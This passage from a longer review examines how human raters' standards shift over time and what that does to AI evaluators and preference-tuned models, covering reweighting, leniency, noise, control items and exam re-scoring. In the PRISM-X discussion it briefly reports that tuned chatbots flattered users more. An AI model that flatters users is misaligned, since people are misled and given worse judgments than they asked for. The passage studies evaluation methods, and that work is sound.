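In the Duke study, weeks passed between ratings, but people's standards can also change within an hour. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, nine people who build products with language models tried a tool that helps users write automatic checks for a model's outputs. The model's task was to pick out well-known people, companies and other entities from tweets. Participants had up to 40 minutes to decide what a good output required, grading examples thumbs-up or thumbs-down as they went.

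Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output. The same five also reinterpreted existing criteria. Two of them, for example, first failed any output that listed something other than a proper noun. After seeing how often this happened, they wanted to require only that most entries be proper nouns. Lowering the pass mark like this is a beta change in the 1976 terminology, while adding a criterion is closer to gamma change. Another participant, deciding whether "Nike" was acceptable when the tweet said "#Nike", said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

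The study was small, and its participants volunteered after seeing a post on Twitter. Some changed earlier grades, but nobody regraded outputs without seeing the first grade, so the study has no figure comparable to Duke's 0.586. The paper goes further and suggests that criteria may never settle, however long people grade, because people adapt them to what the model produces. If so, people would judge a better generator's outputs by a new standard, and an evaluator fitted to judgments of the old outputs would be out of date as soon as the new ones appeared.

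People who revise their standards after seeing examples may be reacting to those particular examples rather than developing better standards. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues, 2026) raises this possibility, asking whether such changes are drift or overfitting. In the study, five dietitians, five math teachers and ten lay people wrote criteria for answers to three requests, such as one for dietary advice. Each participant wrote a first set after reading only the request, then revised or added to it after reading three answers from language models.

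Many of the later criteria reflected features of the answers. Neither the dietitians nor the teachers mentioned visual formatting at first. After seeing answers with headings and bullet points, the dietitians wrote an average of 1.4 criteria about formatting and the teachers 1.8. One answer opened by calling a breakfast cereal a poor choice for the user, and a dietitian then added a rule that answers should give the verdict right away. The criteria from experts, lay people and language models doing the same exercise all became more alike in this phase, as one would expect if they were copying from the same three examples.

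Other changes don't fit that description. A dietitian added a rule against the paleo diet and carb cycling after an answer recommended both for weight loss. The dietitian already had the expertise behind the rule, and the answer only showed that the rule was needed. The new rule changed the wording of the criteria but probably not the dietitian's standards.

All the participants saw the request first and the answers second. Nobody was given the same extra time without answers to read, so Szymanski and colleagues cannot say how many of the new criteria participants would have added just by thinking longer. A better test would show different answers to two similar groups and later have everyone judge a common set. If the groups' criteria grew apart and stayed apart on the common set, the first examples would have shaped people's standards, not just prompted people to state them.

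The same problem could affect the Duke ratings. By the time participants saw their control idea again, they had read six AI-generated ideas in Wave 1 and, in most cases, several new ones in Wave 2. The test for context covered only the ideas shown before the control in the same survey, so it could not detect a lasting effect of Wave 1.

### When a change is better judgment

A rater who changes a score may have improved it. *TASTE* (2026), by Baig, Joren and Benton, tried to produce such improvements to build a test of how well language models judge proposals for AI safety research. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored 135 proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. Four researchers scored each proposal, first alone. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs, for about an hour per 15 proposals, and could revise their scores.

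Two researchers in a pair may agree only because one gave way to the other, so Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preferences with those of the two people in the other pair, who had scored the same proposals but not taken part in the conversation. Chance agreement is 50%.

| The researcher's stated confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
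| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

Overall, the revised scores agreed with the other pair no better than the original scores had. The improvement the team emphasizes, from 53% to 68%, compares all the original preferences with only the strongly confident revised ones. Strongly confident preferences already agreed 59% of the time before discussion, which accounts for about six of the 15 points. The remaining nine-point rise is based on 76 comparisons before discussion and 65 after. Its margin of error would be about 16 points either way even if the comparisons were all independent, which they are not. Researchers could also restate their confidence after talking, so the discussions may have raised agreement among confident judgments partly by making people less sure of their unreliable preferences.

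Averaging scores is another way to reduce noise, without discussion. When Baig and colleagues averaged a confident researcher's original score with the discussion partner's, agreement with the other pair was 57%, slightly lower than without averaging. They infer that discussion adds something that averaging cannot. They may be right, but the 57% comes from only 44 comparisons, too few to be sure.

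The recorded conversations give a better idea of which revisions deserve trust. A language model sorted 129 disagreements by main cause. In 17%, one researcher had misread the proposal, and in another 9%, one did not know of relevant earlier work. A person who changes a score after discovering either problem has a reason that anyone can check, and the new score is better by that person's own standards.

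In 21% of cases, the researchers weighed importance, tractability and novelty differently. A researcher who moves towards a partner's weighting may have been persuaded by a good argument or may have deferred to a more forceful person, and the score doesn't show which. In the largest group of cases, 23%, the researchers had different expectations about facts, such as whether a technique would work in new settings. Discussion can narrow these differences, but only experiments can show who was right.

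The 63 people in the Duke study gave no reasons for their second ratings, so nobody can sort their changes this way. A third rating of the control idea would have helped. If the differences were pure noise, the third rating would typically be as far from the second as from the first, but if people had changed their minds for good, it would be closer to the second.

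## Whether an evaluator keeps its advantage when criteria change

An evaluator fitted to one round of human ratings keeps applying the standard people used in that round. Its advantage is how much higher people rate the ideas it selects, on average, than ideas picked at random from the same pool. Some changes in how people rate ideas shrink this advantage, while others don't affect it.

### A leniency shift leaves the advantage intact

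Suppose a person's rating of an idea has three parts:

rating = *s* + (*w*₁*d*₁ + *w*₂*d*₂ + …) + noise

The *d*s are the idea's scores on separate dimensions, the *w*s are how much each dimension counts, and *s* is the person's leniency. If *s* rises by a point, the selected ideas and the random ones all gain a point, so the order of the ideas and the gap between the two groups stay the same. This holds even if people's leniency shifts by different amounts, because the evaluator only ranks ideas for one person at a time.

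When ratings rise generally, weaker ideas can catch up with those near the top of the scale, because an idea that already gets a 10 cannot go higher. If people start rating unconventional proposals higher but no others, they are giving more weight to unconventionality rather than becoming more lenient overall.

### What a reweighting costs

In a hypothetical large pool of ideas, originality and feasibility are unrelated, and each is scaled to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A researcher defines quality as their weighted sum, with a weight of 3 for originality and 1 for feasibility. Quality then has a standard deviation of √(3² + 1²), or about 3.16.

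If an evaluator reproduces this standard perfectly and shows the top three of 50 ideas, those three will average about 1.9 standard deviations above the mean in quality, mostly because they are more original. They will average 1.9 × 3/3.16 = 1.8 standard deviations above the mean on originality and 1.9 × 1/3.16 = 0.6 on feasibility.

Now the weights change to 1 and 3. By the new standard, the same ideas score 1 × 1.8 + 3 × 0.6 = 3.6, which is 1.14 standard deviations above average. An evaluator refitted to the new weights would reach 1.9, so the old one keeps 1.14/1.9, or 60%, of the possible advantage. For any old weights *w* and new weights *v*,

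share kept = (*w*₁*v*₁ + *w*₂*v*₂ + …) ÷ (√(*w*₁² + *w*₂² + …) × √(*v*₁² + *v*₂² + …))

This is the cosine of the angle between the two sets of weights when they are drawn as arrows from the same point. The angle here is 53 degrees.

The researcher who rated ideas A and B in March and April made this swap, and it completely reversed their order because A's lead in originality equaled its deficit in feasibility. The table shows how much the effect of changing the weights depends on whether originality and feasibility are correlated in the pool. The old weights are always 3 for originality and 1 for feasibility.

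| New weights | Share kept if the qualities are unrelated | If they go together (correlation 0.5) | If they conflict (correlation −0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 1 | 99% | over 99% | 98% |
| 1 and 1 | 89% | 96% | 76% |
| 1 and 3 | 60% | 85% | 14% |
| 0 and 1 | 32% | 69% | −19% |

Small changes in weights barely reduce the evaluator's advantage, because the cosine of a small angle is close to 1. Large changes can eliminate or even reverse that advantage if original ideas tend to be hard to carry out. In the bottom right corner, the researcher no longer cares about originality and would do better picking ideas at random than using the old evaluator.

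Real evaluators match even the old ratings imperfectly. If an evaluator's correlation with the old ratings is *r*, and its errors are unrelated to the dimensions, its correlation with the new ratings is *r* times the share kept. Swapping the weights from 3 and 1 to 1 and 3 would lower the Duke evaluator's correlation from 0.320 to 0.192, almost the same as the untuned evaluator's correlation with the old ratings. But the untuned evaluator's correlation would also change. If people's new priorities resembled its hand-set weights, it could outperform the tuned evaluator.

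The group's weights showed no significant change in the Duke data, and the cosine indicates that any change the study missed was probably harmless. With the weights that Zhang and colleagues estimate in the revised version, cutting originality's weight by a third would reduce the evaluator's advantage by less than 1%. Originality's weight would have needed to change by roughly 0.2 to reach significance. If all eight weights had moved by that much, in the most damaging combination of directions, an evaluator fitted to the old weights would still keep about 88% of its advantage, assuming the dimensions were unrelated. These results apply only to the group average.

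### Noise sets a ceiling from the start

Rating noise lowers the correlation between an evaluator's scores and any one day's ratings, but by the same amount in every round. The estimated ceiling on this correlation for the Duke ratings, about 0.6 to 0.8, applies to both Wave 1 and Wave 2. Noise in later ratings doesn't reduce the evaluator's average advantage either, because raters are as likely to score the selected ideas too high as too low.

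An evaluator fitted to a small set of ratings partly learns the noise in them, so it performs better on those ratings than on any others. Its measured advantage can therefore drop once, on the first new ratings, but it then stays level, so a continuing decline must have some other cause.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) suggests how low the ceiling on an evaluator's measured accuracy can be. People compared two chatbot answers to a question of their own, one written with access to personal information about them and one without. Ten of them repeated 75 of these comparisons three days later, with their earlier choices hidden. They chose the same answer 68% of the time. If each judgment has the same chance of departing from the person's settled preference, about 80% of single judgments reflect that preference (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68). An evaluator that always predicted people's settled preferences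 would then match only about 80% of their individual judgments.

People repeated their choice 74% of the time when they had first called one answer much better, and 59% of the time when they had called it slightly better. The team therefore trained and tested its evaluator only on strong preferences. This is a sensible way to raise the highest accuracy an evaluator could reach, but with 75 comparisons, the difference between the two rates could easily be chance.

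### The weaker correlation in Wave 2

The Duke paper reports that people's weights were stable but describes the gain from tuning as transient. These claims are hard to reconcile, because leniency alone cannot make an evaluator obsolete if the weights are stable. An evaluator that selected better ideas by the Wave 1 standard should have kept doing so in Wave 2, when people ranked ideas by much the same standard, even if they rated more generously. If the corrected gain is near zero, the more likely explanations are that tuning never produced much of a gain or that the study could not detect it.

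The first version of the paper contained a more direct sign of decay. The aligned evaluator's correlation with human ratings was 0.320 on the Wave 1 ideas and "significantly weaker" on the Wave 2 ideas, though the text gives no figure for Wave 2. Zhang and colleagues left this analysis out of the revised version, which still mentions two checks of the calibration but describes only one.

The decline may well have nothing to do with changing criteria. Scores that barely vary correlate weakly with anything else, and in Wave 2, participants saw only the ideas that the aligned evaluator itself had ranked highest. In a bell-shaped pool, the scores of the top three ideas of 50 have only about 0.45 times the spread of the whole pool's scores. If *r* is the correlation across the pool and *u* is that ratio, then

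correlation among the selected ideas = *ur* ÷ √(1 − *r*² + *u*²*r*²)

With *r* at 0.320 and *u* at 0.45, the expected correlation in Wave 2 is 0.15. The correlation would fall by about half even if nobody's judgment had changed. The Wave 1 ideas were also selected, but by the old evaluator, so the aligned evaluator's scores for them probably varied more. Because of that selection, 0.320 may understate the correlation across the pool. If the true figure is 0.4, the expected correlation in Wave 2 is still only 0.19. The aligned evaluator may also have had an unfair advantage in Wave 1 if the 0.320 includes ideas used to fit it.

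The public survey responses would allow a cleaner test. On average, 2.78 of each participant's six AI-generated ideas appeared in both waves, so there are about 175 ideas that the same person rated twice. The evaluator's scores for those ideas are fixed, so selection affects their correlations with the first and second ratings equally. A lower correlation with the second ratings would be evidence that people's criteria had moved away from the evaluator's.

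### Models tested on later sessions

*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) had better data for this question, because its models could be fitted to people's choices in one session and tested on their choices in later sessions. Lay participants decided which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. They were told eight features of each patient, including the years of life a transplant would add, the number of dependent children, the time on the waiting list and past violent crimes.

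Each session contained 60 pairs and took about 22 minutes. People could take part in up to five sessions, on average about 45 hours apart. Of the 1,227 who passed the attention checks, 404 completed at least three sessions and 132 completed all five. Participants chose between patients instead of scoring them, so leniency could not affect their answers. That leaves reweighting and noise as possible explanations for changes in those answers.

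Six of the pairs appeared twice in every session, with the layout shuffled to make them hard to recognize. They ranged from easy, with seven features favoring one patient and one favoring the other, to hard, with four favoring each. On average, people departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, with higher rates on the harder pairs. Two single answers from the same person can disagree up to twice as often as one answer departs from the usual one, so answers on the harder pairs may have been about as unstable as those in the chatbot comparisons.

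Keswani and colleagues argue that the changes in people's answers were not just random noise, because these changes were more common when people found a pair difficult, considered many features or thought for longer. The link with difficulty is weak evidence, because random noise would also change more answers on difficult pairs, where a small shift in judgment can reverse the choice.

Their second measure comes closer to measuring reweighting. They fitted a separate model to each person's answers from each session, then checked how often two models of the same person made the same prediction about 10,000 random pairs, after allowing for chance agreement. Agreement declined only slightly as the time between sessions grew (a correlation of −0.12).

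To find out whose preferences were hard to predict, the team split participants at the median on how steady their answers were and how steady their fitted models were. On these measures, 147 people were steady on both, 153 were unsteady on both, and the rest were steady on only one. For small neural networks each trained on one person's choices, the error rate on held-out choices was 16 percentage points higher among people unsteady on both measures than among those steady on both. For a single GPT-2 model trained on everyone's pooled choices, the difference was 5 points, but this model did worse than the personal ones in every group.

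Errors also grew with time, most clearly among unsteady people. For them, the rise was significant when the model had learned from the first, third or fourth session, and just short of it for the second. The steady group's errors rose slightly too, in three of the four cases. The sizes matter more than the significance tests here. For models trained on the first session, the published regression (assuming natural logarithms) works out as follows:

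| Group | Error 10 choices after training | Error 240 choices after training |
|---|---|---|
| Steady | 15% | 17% |
| Unsteady | 27% | 31% |

The two groups were already 12 points apart at the start, and four more sessions added 4 points to the unsteady group's errors. In this study, then, most of the trouble with unsteady people came from the limit their inconsistency set on accuracy from the start, and little came from decay over time. The sessions spanned less than two weeks, though, and the authors expect larger changes over longer periods.

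The cause of the decay is uncertain. In the unsteady group, the estimated importance of the features shifted a lot between sessions, which looks like reweighting. But each set of weights was estimated from 60 answers, and inconsistent answers make such estimates vary even when a person's priorities don't change. The measure of shift also adds up the changes between sessions, so it can only grow.

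Steady people relied more and more on the feature that mattered most to them. They may have been taking a shortcut as they got tired, which would make their earlier answers the better guide. It is also possible that practice clarified what they cared about, and then the later answers would be more useful. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers cannot tell which explanation is right from choices alone and need to ask people for their reasons.

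### Discounting old preferences

When preferences really do change, developers can give recent answers more weight. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, built this into direct preference optimization (DPO), a common way of training a language model on pairs of answers. DPO raises the probability of the answer people preferred, relative to the one they rejected, without fitting a separate evaluator first. Ordinary DPO treats all pairs alike. The new method, non-stationary DPO, multiplies each pair's contribution by a discount that depends on its age:

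total loss = sum over all pairs of *γ*^age × loss on the pair

Here *γ* is a number between 0 and 1, and the newest pairs have an age of 0. With *γ* at 0.95, a pair 14 steps old counts about half as much as a new one, and a pair 50 steps old counts about 8% as much. As *γ* approaches 1, the method becomes ordinary DPO.

The team tested it on simulated drift, mostly with Llama 2, a small model from 2023. Nobody in the experiments changed their mind. Instead, the team spread existing data over 100 artificial time steps and switched the source of the preferences partway through:

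- In a purely mathematical test, the underlying weights turned gradually through a right angle, so that by the cosine rule nothing of the old standard carried over.
- In a set of questions about world affairs, the preferred answers moved gradually from American opinion to German, Japanese or Brazilian opinion.
- In two sets of chatbot answers, one automated scorer replaced another, for instance a scorer for safety in place of one for helpfulness.

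On the opinion questions, non-stationary DPO ranked over 60% of new pairs correctly, compared with about 55% for the methods that ignored time. On the chatbot answers, its lead reached 20 points when nearly all the preferences had flipped shortly before the end, which left few examples of the new preferences. Ordinary DPO did just as well when the two scorers differed on 70% or fewer of the preferences.

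The team tested the method under favorable conditions. For the opinion data, they kept only answers on which the two countries differed clearly. In the test with the safety scorer, they set *γ* with a formula that included the date of the switch, which a developer would not know. Their mathematical guarantee likewise assumes a known limit on how far preferences can move. The guarantee is also weak, because halving the error bound takes 16 times as much data, compared with four times for standard methods when preferences are constant.

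The method also needs dated preferences from every step. The Duke evaluator was fitted to ratings from a single date, so discounting would have shrunk every rating's contribution equally and left the fitted weights unchanged.

If the changes are noise, discounting older answers does harm, because the newest answers are no more accurate and the discount wastes information. With *γ* at 0.95 and 100 equal batches of data, the result has as much random error as an undiscounted fit to about 39 batches. Son and colleagues found no loss when they ran their method on data without drift, but they had thousands of pairs to spare, unlike a developer with 246 rated ideas.

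*PEARL* (2026) addresses cases where only some users change, and aims to forget old preferences selectively instead of discounting everyone's. In one simulation, three quarters of the users reversed their preferences over three rounds and then kept the new ones for seven more. Every method's average reward fell sharply during the change, but by the end PEARL led a simpler method by 3.6 points because it had spent the early rounds trying options whose value was uncertain. The simulation leaves out continuous drift on the grounds that real preferences settle after a transition. *Who Validates the Validators?* suggested that preferences don't settle among people who grade a model's outputs, but neither work followed anyone for long enough to resolve the question.

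The natural remedy for noise is to discount unreliable answers, whatever their date. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that many recorded preferences are not settled attitudes, because people answer questions on which they have no opinion or improvise a judgment from whatever the question brings to mind. A developer could give less weight to people who answer inconsistently. But in the kidney study, the people who considered more features were also less consistent, which suggests that this weighting would tilt an evaluator towards people who judge by one or two features. For research ideas, the evaluator could end up learning mostly from people who look at little besides novelty.

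### Preferences collected years or days apart

*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that one round of human ratings can still be useful two years later. In 2023, 1,500 people in 75 countries rated chatbot answers. Two years later, 530 of them talked with four models side by side, without knowing which was which. The first was an unmodified Llama model with 8 billion parameters. The second was a copy tuned on everyone's 2023 ratings, and the third was a copy tuned in a way that also adapted to the individual. The fourth was an untuned Llama model with a description of the person in its instructions.

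People preferred both tuned models to the other two. They chose side by side, so leniency can't explain the preference. Tuning to two-year-old ratings therefore gave a real advantage by later standards.

But nobody had compared these models in 2023, so the advantage may once have been larger. It also came mostly from tastes that people share, since adapting to the individual added very little. The tuned models wrote longer answers, flattered users more and did more to build a relationship with them. People's liking for these traits may last longer than a scientist's view of what makes a research idea worth pursuing.

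Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, collected ratings much closer together, but gave people a reason to change them. Their browser extension asked eight people to rate a chatbot's answer right after the conversation, and again when an email on the same subject arrived, such as a booking confirmation after a conversation about travel. The 71 resulting pairs of ratings were on average 44 hours apart. Trust changed in 40 pairs, falling in 32. It was the only one of five dimensions to change significantly (P = 0.045), and the change would not be significant after correcting for five tests. The second survey also asked people directly whether they would now rate the answer differently, which may have prompted some of the changes.

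The interviews are more informative than the averages. One participant had confidently passed on a chatbot's account of a workplace policy to colleagues, then learned from one of them that the policy had been repealed. This changed what the participant knew about the answer without changing their standards, since accuracy mattered as much as before. In the rating formula, the *d*s changed while *s* and the *w*s stayed the same.

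A change like this can reorder items as much as reweighting the criteria can, because it lowers the ratings of only the answers that turn out to be wrong. Refitting the evaluator to the later ratings would help only if the text contained some sign of which answers were wrong.

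## How an unchanged control item separates improvement from leniency

A control item, which raters see unchanged in both rounds, lets researchers estimate the change in leniency and subtract it from the raw gain. Economists call this method difference-in-differences.

### The subtraction, step by step

A person's rating of an item can be written as a sum of four parts:

rating = *a* + *q* + *L* + noise

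Here *a* is the rater's usual level, which is low for strict people and high for generous ones. The item's quality is *q*, and *L* is the rater's leniency on that date. If the old batch has an average quality of *q*₁ and the tuned batch *q*₂, the raw gain is

(*a* + *q*₂ + *L*₂) − (*a* + *q*₁ + *L*₁) + noise = (*q*₂ − *q*₁) + (*L*₂ − *L*₁) + noise

The rater's usual level cancels, because the same person rated both batches. What remains is the improvement plus the leniency shift. The control item has the same quality, *c*, in both rounds, so its change is

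(*a* + *c* + *L*₂) − (*a* + *c* + *L*₁) + noise = (*L*₂ − *L*₁) + noise

Subtracting the control's change from the raw gain removes the leniency shift:

corrected gain = (*q*₂ − *q*₁) + the noise from both changes

In an invented example, tuning has improved the ideas by half a point for each of three raters, and the raters' leniency has risen by 1, 0 and 0.5 points. To keep the arithmetic simple, the batch averages contain no noise. The control ratings are single whole numbers and do contain noise.

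| Rater | Ideas, before and after | Raw gain | Control, before and after | Control's change | Corrected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5.0, 6.5 | +1.5 | 7, 8 | +1 | +0.5 |
| Ben | 3.5, 4.0 | +0.5 | 6, 5 | −1 | +1.5 |
| Cho | 6.0, 7.0 | +1.0 | 7, 9 | +2 | −1.0 |
| Average | 4.8, 5.8 | +1.0 | 6.7, 7.3 | +0.67 | +0.33 |

The average raw gain is twice the true improvement. The average corrected gain is closer, but with three raters that is partly luck. The individual results are useless because they make it look as if tuning helped Ben a great deal and harmed Cho.

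In the Duke study, Zhang and colleagues subtracted each participant's own change on the control item because they assumed that people's ratings drift differently. When everyone completes both rounds, this gives the same average as subtracting the group's average change on that item (here, 1.0 − 0.67), so the individual correction doesn't make the group result more precise.

### When leniency shifts unevenly

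The subtraction works only if leniency changes by the same amount for the control and the tuned ideas. Economists call this the parallel trends assumption. Roth and Sant'Anna (2020) define it in *When Is Parallel Trends Sensitive to Functional Form?* as the assumption that, without treatment, the treated group would have changed by as much on average as the comparison group. For idea ratings, this means that the ratings of a second batch chosen by the old method would have risen by as much as the control's did.

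If tuning has no effect but raters become one point more lenient toward AI-generated proposals, while their ratings of a human-written control stay the same, the corrected result is a false gain of 1 point. If they instead become one point more lenient toward the control alone, a real improvement of 0.5 points appears as a corrected loss of 0.5.

Economists often look for reassurance by checking whether the two groups moved together before the treatment. Roth and Sant'Anna warn that parallel trends beforehand are neither necessary nor sufficient for parallel trends afterwards. Another approach is sensitivity analysis, one of the tools covered in *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (2022), a review they wrote with Bilinski and Poe. It examines how the conclusion would change if the parallel trends assumption failed in particular ways. In the simplest version with a single control,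 a corrected gain of 0.5 disappears if leniency towards the AI ideas rose by half a point more than leniency towards the control.

The tuned ideas can also affect how people rate the control, because people judge items partly by comparing them with the others they see. The best measurements of this effect come from synthetic speech. For *How do Voices from Past Speech Synthesis Challenges Compare Today?* (2021), Cooper and Yamagishi had 304 listeners rate samples from 187 systems, including natural speech, on a scale from 1 to 5. In *Investigating Range-Equalizing Bias in Mean Opinion Score Ratings of Synthesized Speech* (2023), the same researchers had new listeners rate only the top half of those systems, or the top quarter, and so on down to the best 11. None of those 11 had received a 1 in the original test, but listeners who heard only those 11 gave many 1s. The lowest-ranked of the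 11 fell by 1.28 points.

Some of that fall probably has other causes. The original listeners were native Japanese speakers and the new ones native English speakers, and systems picked for high scores in one test tend to score lower in the next. But systems near the bottom of each new test fell the most, while some of the best rose slightly, as one would expect if people stretch their ratings to fill the scale.

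If being rated alongside better ideas lowers every item's score equally, subtracting the control's change removes the effect, as it does any other change in leniency. An uneven effect biases the corrected gain, in a direction that depends on where the control sits on the rating scale. Suppose the AI ideas improve by half a point. A control near the bottom of the range might now look worse and lose 0.3 points, so the corrected gain would be 0.8. A control near the top might keep its score while raters still spread the AI ideas over the lower part of the scale and rate them only 0.2 points higher, so the corrected gain would be 0.2.

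### When raters remember the control

The control is the only item that people are certain to see twice. If a second reading makes it clearer and raises its score by 0.4 points, subtracting that rise as leniency makes a real improvement of 0.5 points look like 0.1. Remembering the control can cause the opposite error. A rater who recalls giving it a 7 may do so again to be consistent, even after becoming half a point more generous. The control's score then doesn't change, so tuning that had no effect appears to have added half a point.

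Zhang and colleagues ran a small check on 24 other participants, none of them faculty, who rated the same seven ideas in both waves. Ratings rose by 0.13 points on average (95% confidence interval −0.24 to 0.51). The team takes this as exploratory evidence that repeating the survey does not by itself raise ratings. A large familiarity effect is unlikely, unless participants also became stricter and the two effects canceled out. But an effect of 0.4 points, nearly as large as the average change in the control's rating, remains possible. The interval may also be too narrow if it treats the 168 pairs of ratings as independent, since each person supplied seven of them.

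### Ceilings, unequal points and a highly rated control

A control item near the top of the scale has little room to rise. If raters become 2 points more generous, AI ideas rated 5 go to 7, but a control rated 9 can only reach 10. Subtracting the control's rise then removes 1 point instead of 2, leaving a false gain of 1.

Even without a ceiling, greater generosity may not add the same number of points to every score. Suppose it raises every score by 10%. A control at 8 gains 0.8 and AI ideas at 5 gain 0.5, so the corrected gain is −0.3 even though no idea has changed. Using logarithms of the scores would fix this, because equal percentage increases become equal differences, but it would produce a false gain if generosity added the same number of points to every score.

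Roth and Sant'Anna worked out when this choice of scale doesn't matter. Parallel trends hold on every scale that keeps the order of the scores only in these cases:

- The two groups would have the same distribution of outcomes in each period without treatment, as they do when researchers assign the treatment at random.
- Neither group's distribution would change over time without treatment.
- The population is a mixture, with one part fitting the first description and the rest fitting the second.

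They also propose a test, which checks whether parallel trends would imply a negative share at any rating. Suppose the share of control ideas rated 8 falls from 30% to 10%. If only 5% of the AI ideas started with an 8, the same fall of 20 percentage points would leave −15%. That is impossible, so trends cannot be parallel on every scale, and researchers have to defend the one they use. When the economists compared American states that raised their minimum wage between 2007 and 2015 with states that did not, the calculation implied a negative number of workers earning about $5 to $7 an hour. They found no such problem with 2010 as the starting year, though passing the test doesn't prove that the choice of scale is harmless.

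The Duke control does not clearly meet the first two conditions. It came from a published paper, and participants rated it substantially higher than the AI-generated ideas, so the two sets of ratings clearly had different distributions. Stable ratings over time can't be assumed either, because the control is there to test for that. The correction therefore relies on leniency adding the same number of points high on the scale as in the middle. Among the control ideas, highly rated ones changed no more or less than poorly rated ones (slope −0.008, P = 0.862). This is mild evidence against a strong ceiling effect, but it doesn't show that people treat human and AI ideas alike.

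A published idea has some advantages as a control, because other scientists have already vetted it and researchers can keep using it however often the AI system changes. But ideas drawn at random from the old AI batch would be a closer match. Apart from any effect of having been seen before, they would resemble the ideas they represent, and the correction would no longer depend on how raters use different parts of the scale.

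### What the control misses when criteria are reweighted

The rating formula gives each item one fixed quality, *q*, but a reweighting changes *q* by a different amount for each item. With a single control, the result therefore depends on which item is used as the control.

Suppose a researcher gives originality three quarters of the weight in March and one quarter in April, with the rest going to feasibility. Her leniency doesn't change, and her ratings have no noise. The old batch averages 5 on both qualities, so it scores 5 under either weighting. The tuned batch, chosen by the March standard, averages 7 for originality and 4 for feasibility. It scores 6.25 by the March weights, an improvement of 1.25, but only 4.75 by the April weights, so the raw gain is −0.25.

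| Control's originality and feasibility | March rating | April rating | Control's change | Corrected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 and 4 | 7 | 5 | −2 | +1.75 |
| 6 and 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 | −0.25 |
| 4 and 8 | 5 | 7 | +2 | −2.25 |

The balanced control leads to the right conclusion for April, but its rating never changes, so it doesn't show that anything has happened. Someone who saw only that row would conclude that tuning had failed from the start, when it had produced a good gain that the new weights eliminated. The ratings of the other two controls do change, but a researcher with only one of them would mistake the change for leniency.

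Several controls with different strengths would expose the problem. If ratings fall for the more original controls and rise for the more feasible ones, by more than noise can explain, leniency alone can't be the cause. This kind of uneven drift occurs in exam marking. Measurement Incorporated's *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* reports that essay scorers became slightly stricter on some traits and moderately more lenient on others. These shifts changed students' final results by less than one point on scales spanning more than 400 points.

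### How much noise the control adds

Subtraction removes leniency at the price of extra noise, because the control's ratings are noisy too. Suppose *n* people each rate *m* ideas and *k* control items per round. If the noise in one rating has a standard deviation of σ and is independent from rating to rating, then

variance of the average corrected gain = (2σ²/*m* + 2σ²/*k* + τ²) ÷ *n*

The 2s appear because each change involves two ratings. The last term, τ², is the variance of the true improvement across raters, which may be large when each rater sees ideas on a different topic. The standard error is the square root of the whole expression, and the 95% margin of error is about twice the standard error.

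With six ideas and one control, the control contributes six sevenths of the rating noise, because averaging reduces the noise from the six ideas but not from the single control. Based on Zhang and colleagues' figures for the control idea, σ is about 1.6 points. The table assumes that value, 50 raters, six ideas per round and the same true improvement for everyone.

| Controls per rater | 95% margin of error, in points |
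|---|---|
| 1 | ±0.68 |
| 2 | ±0.51 |
| 3 | ±0.44 |
| 6 | ±0.36 |

Using six control items instead of one narrows the margin of error as much as having three and a half times as many raters. Adding more controls can't bring it below ±0.26, because that much comes from noise in the ratings of the ideas themselves.

Skipping the correction to avoid the noise would leave any shared leniency shift in the result, however many people take part. The raw gain also has its own noise if some raters become more generous than others.

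Adding controls makes a survey longer, and people may get tired or drop out. The Duke survey already took 20 to 30 minutes for seven ideas, and Zhang and colleagues used only one control because they wanted more people to respond. Replacing some ideas with controls would keep the survey the same length. For a fixed number of items, rating noise is lowest when about half are controls. Four ideas and three controls would have half the noise variance of six ideas and one control.

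### Re-scoring old exam answers

Exam organizations have used repeated items for decades. The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) tracks what American students know over time, and trained people score the written answers. If this year's scorers are more generous than the last ones, students will seem to have improved. NAEP therefore has current scorers mark answers from an earlier assessment and compares their scores with the original ones.

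For each question, NAEP divides the average difference between the old and new scores by its standard error, which shrinks as scorers mark more of the old answers. Under the rule in NAEP's *t statistics*, a documentation page from 2009, scoring stops if the result is below −1.5 or above 1.5. Scorers then usually discuss some answers or retrain before they continue. These limits are tight, so with many answers about 15% of the checks raise a false alarm, which is tolerable when an alarm leads only to a discussion.

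NAEP can bring its scorers back to the old standard because a written guide defines that standard. No such guide exists for judging research ideas, and retraining scientists to judge as they did last month would defeat the purpose of asking them. A closer precedent is *The Effect of Year-to-Year Rater Variation on IRT Linking*, which re-scored the first year's answers in a statewide exam and used the new scores to adjust the second year's results.

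Re-scoring can also make scorers seem to drift when they haven't. In *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift* (2025), Donoghue and Sgammato, of the testing organization ETS, show that the measured drift depends on which test papers scorers see again. In an extreme case, all scorers toss a coin to decide between a 1 and a 2. If 90 of the 100 papers selected for re-scoring got a 2 the first time, their average was 1.9. The second time it will be about 1.5, and the scorers will seem to have become much stricter.

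Donoghue and Sgammato propose grouping the papers by original score and analyzing each group separately. For papers that had a second scorer in the first year, researchers can compare that person's scores with the new ones. In Donoghue and Sgammato's simulations, this method controlled false alarms however the papers were chosen, while the usual paired comparison did so only when the selection matched the original mix of scores.

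The same problem arises when researchers pick a control because it did well in the first round. Its rating will tend to fall in the next round, and subtracting that fall will exaggerate the gain. Zhang and colleagues avoided this by choosing the control ideas before anyone had rated them.

### Anchoring vignettes

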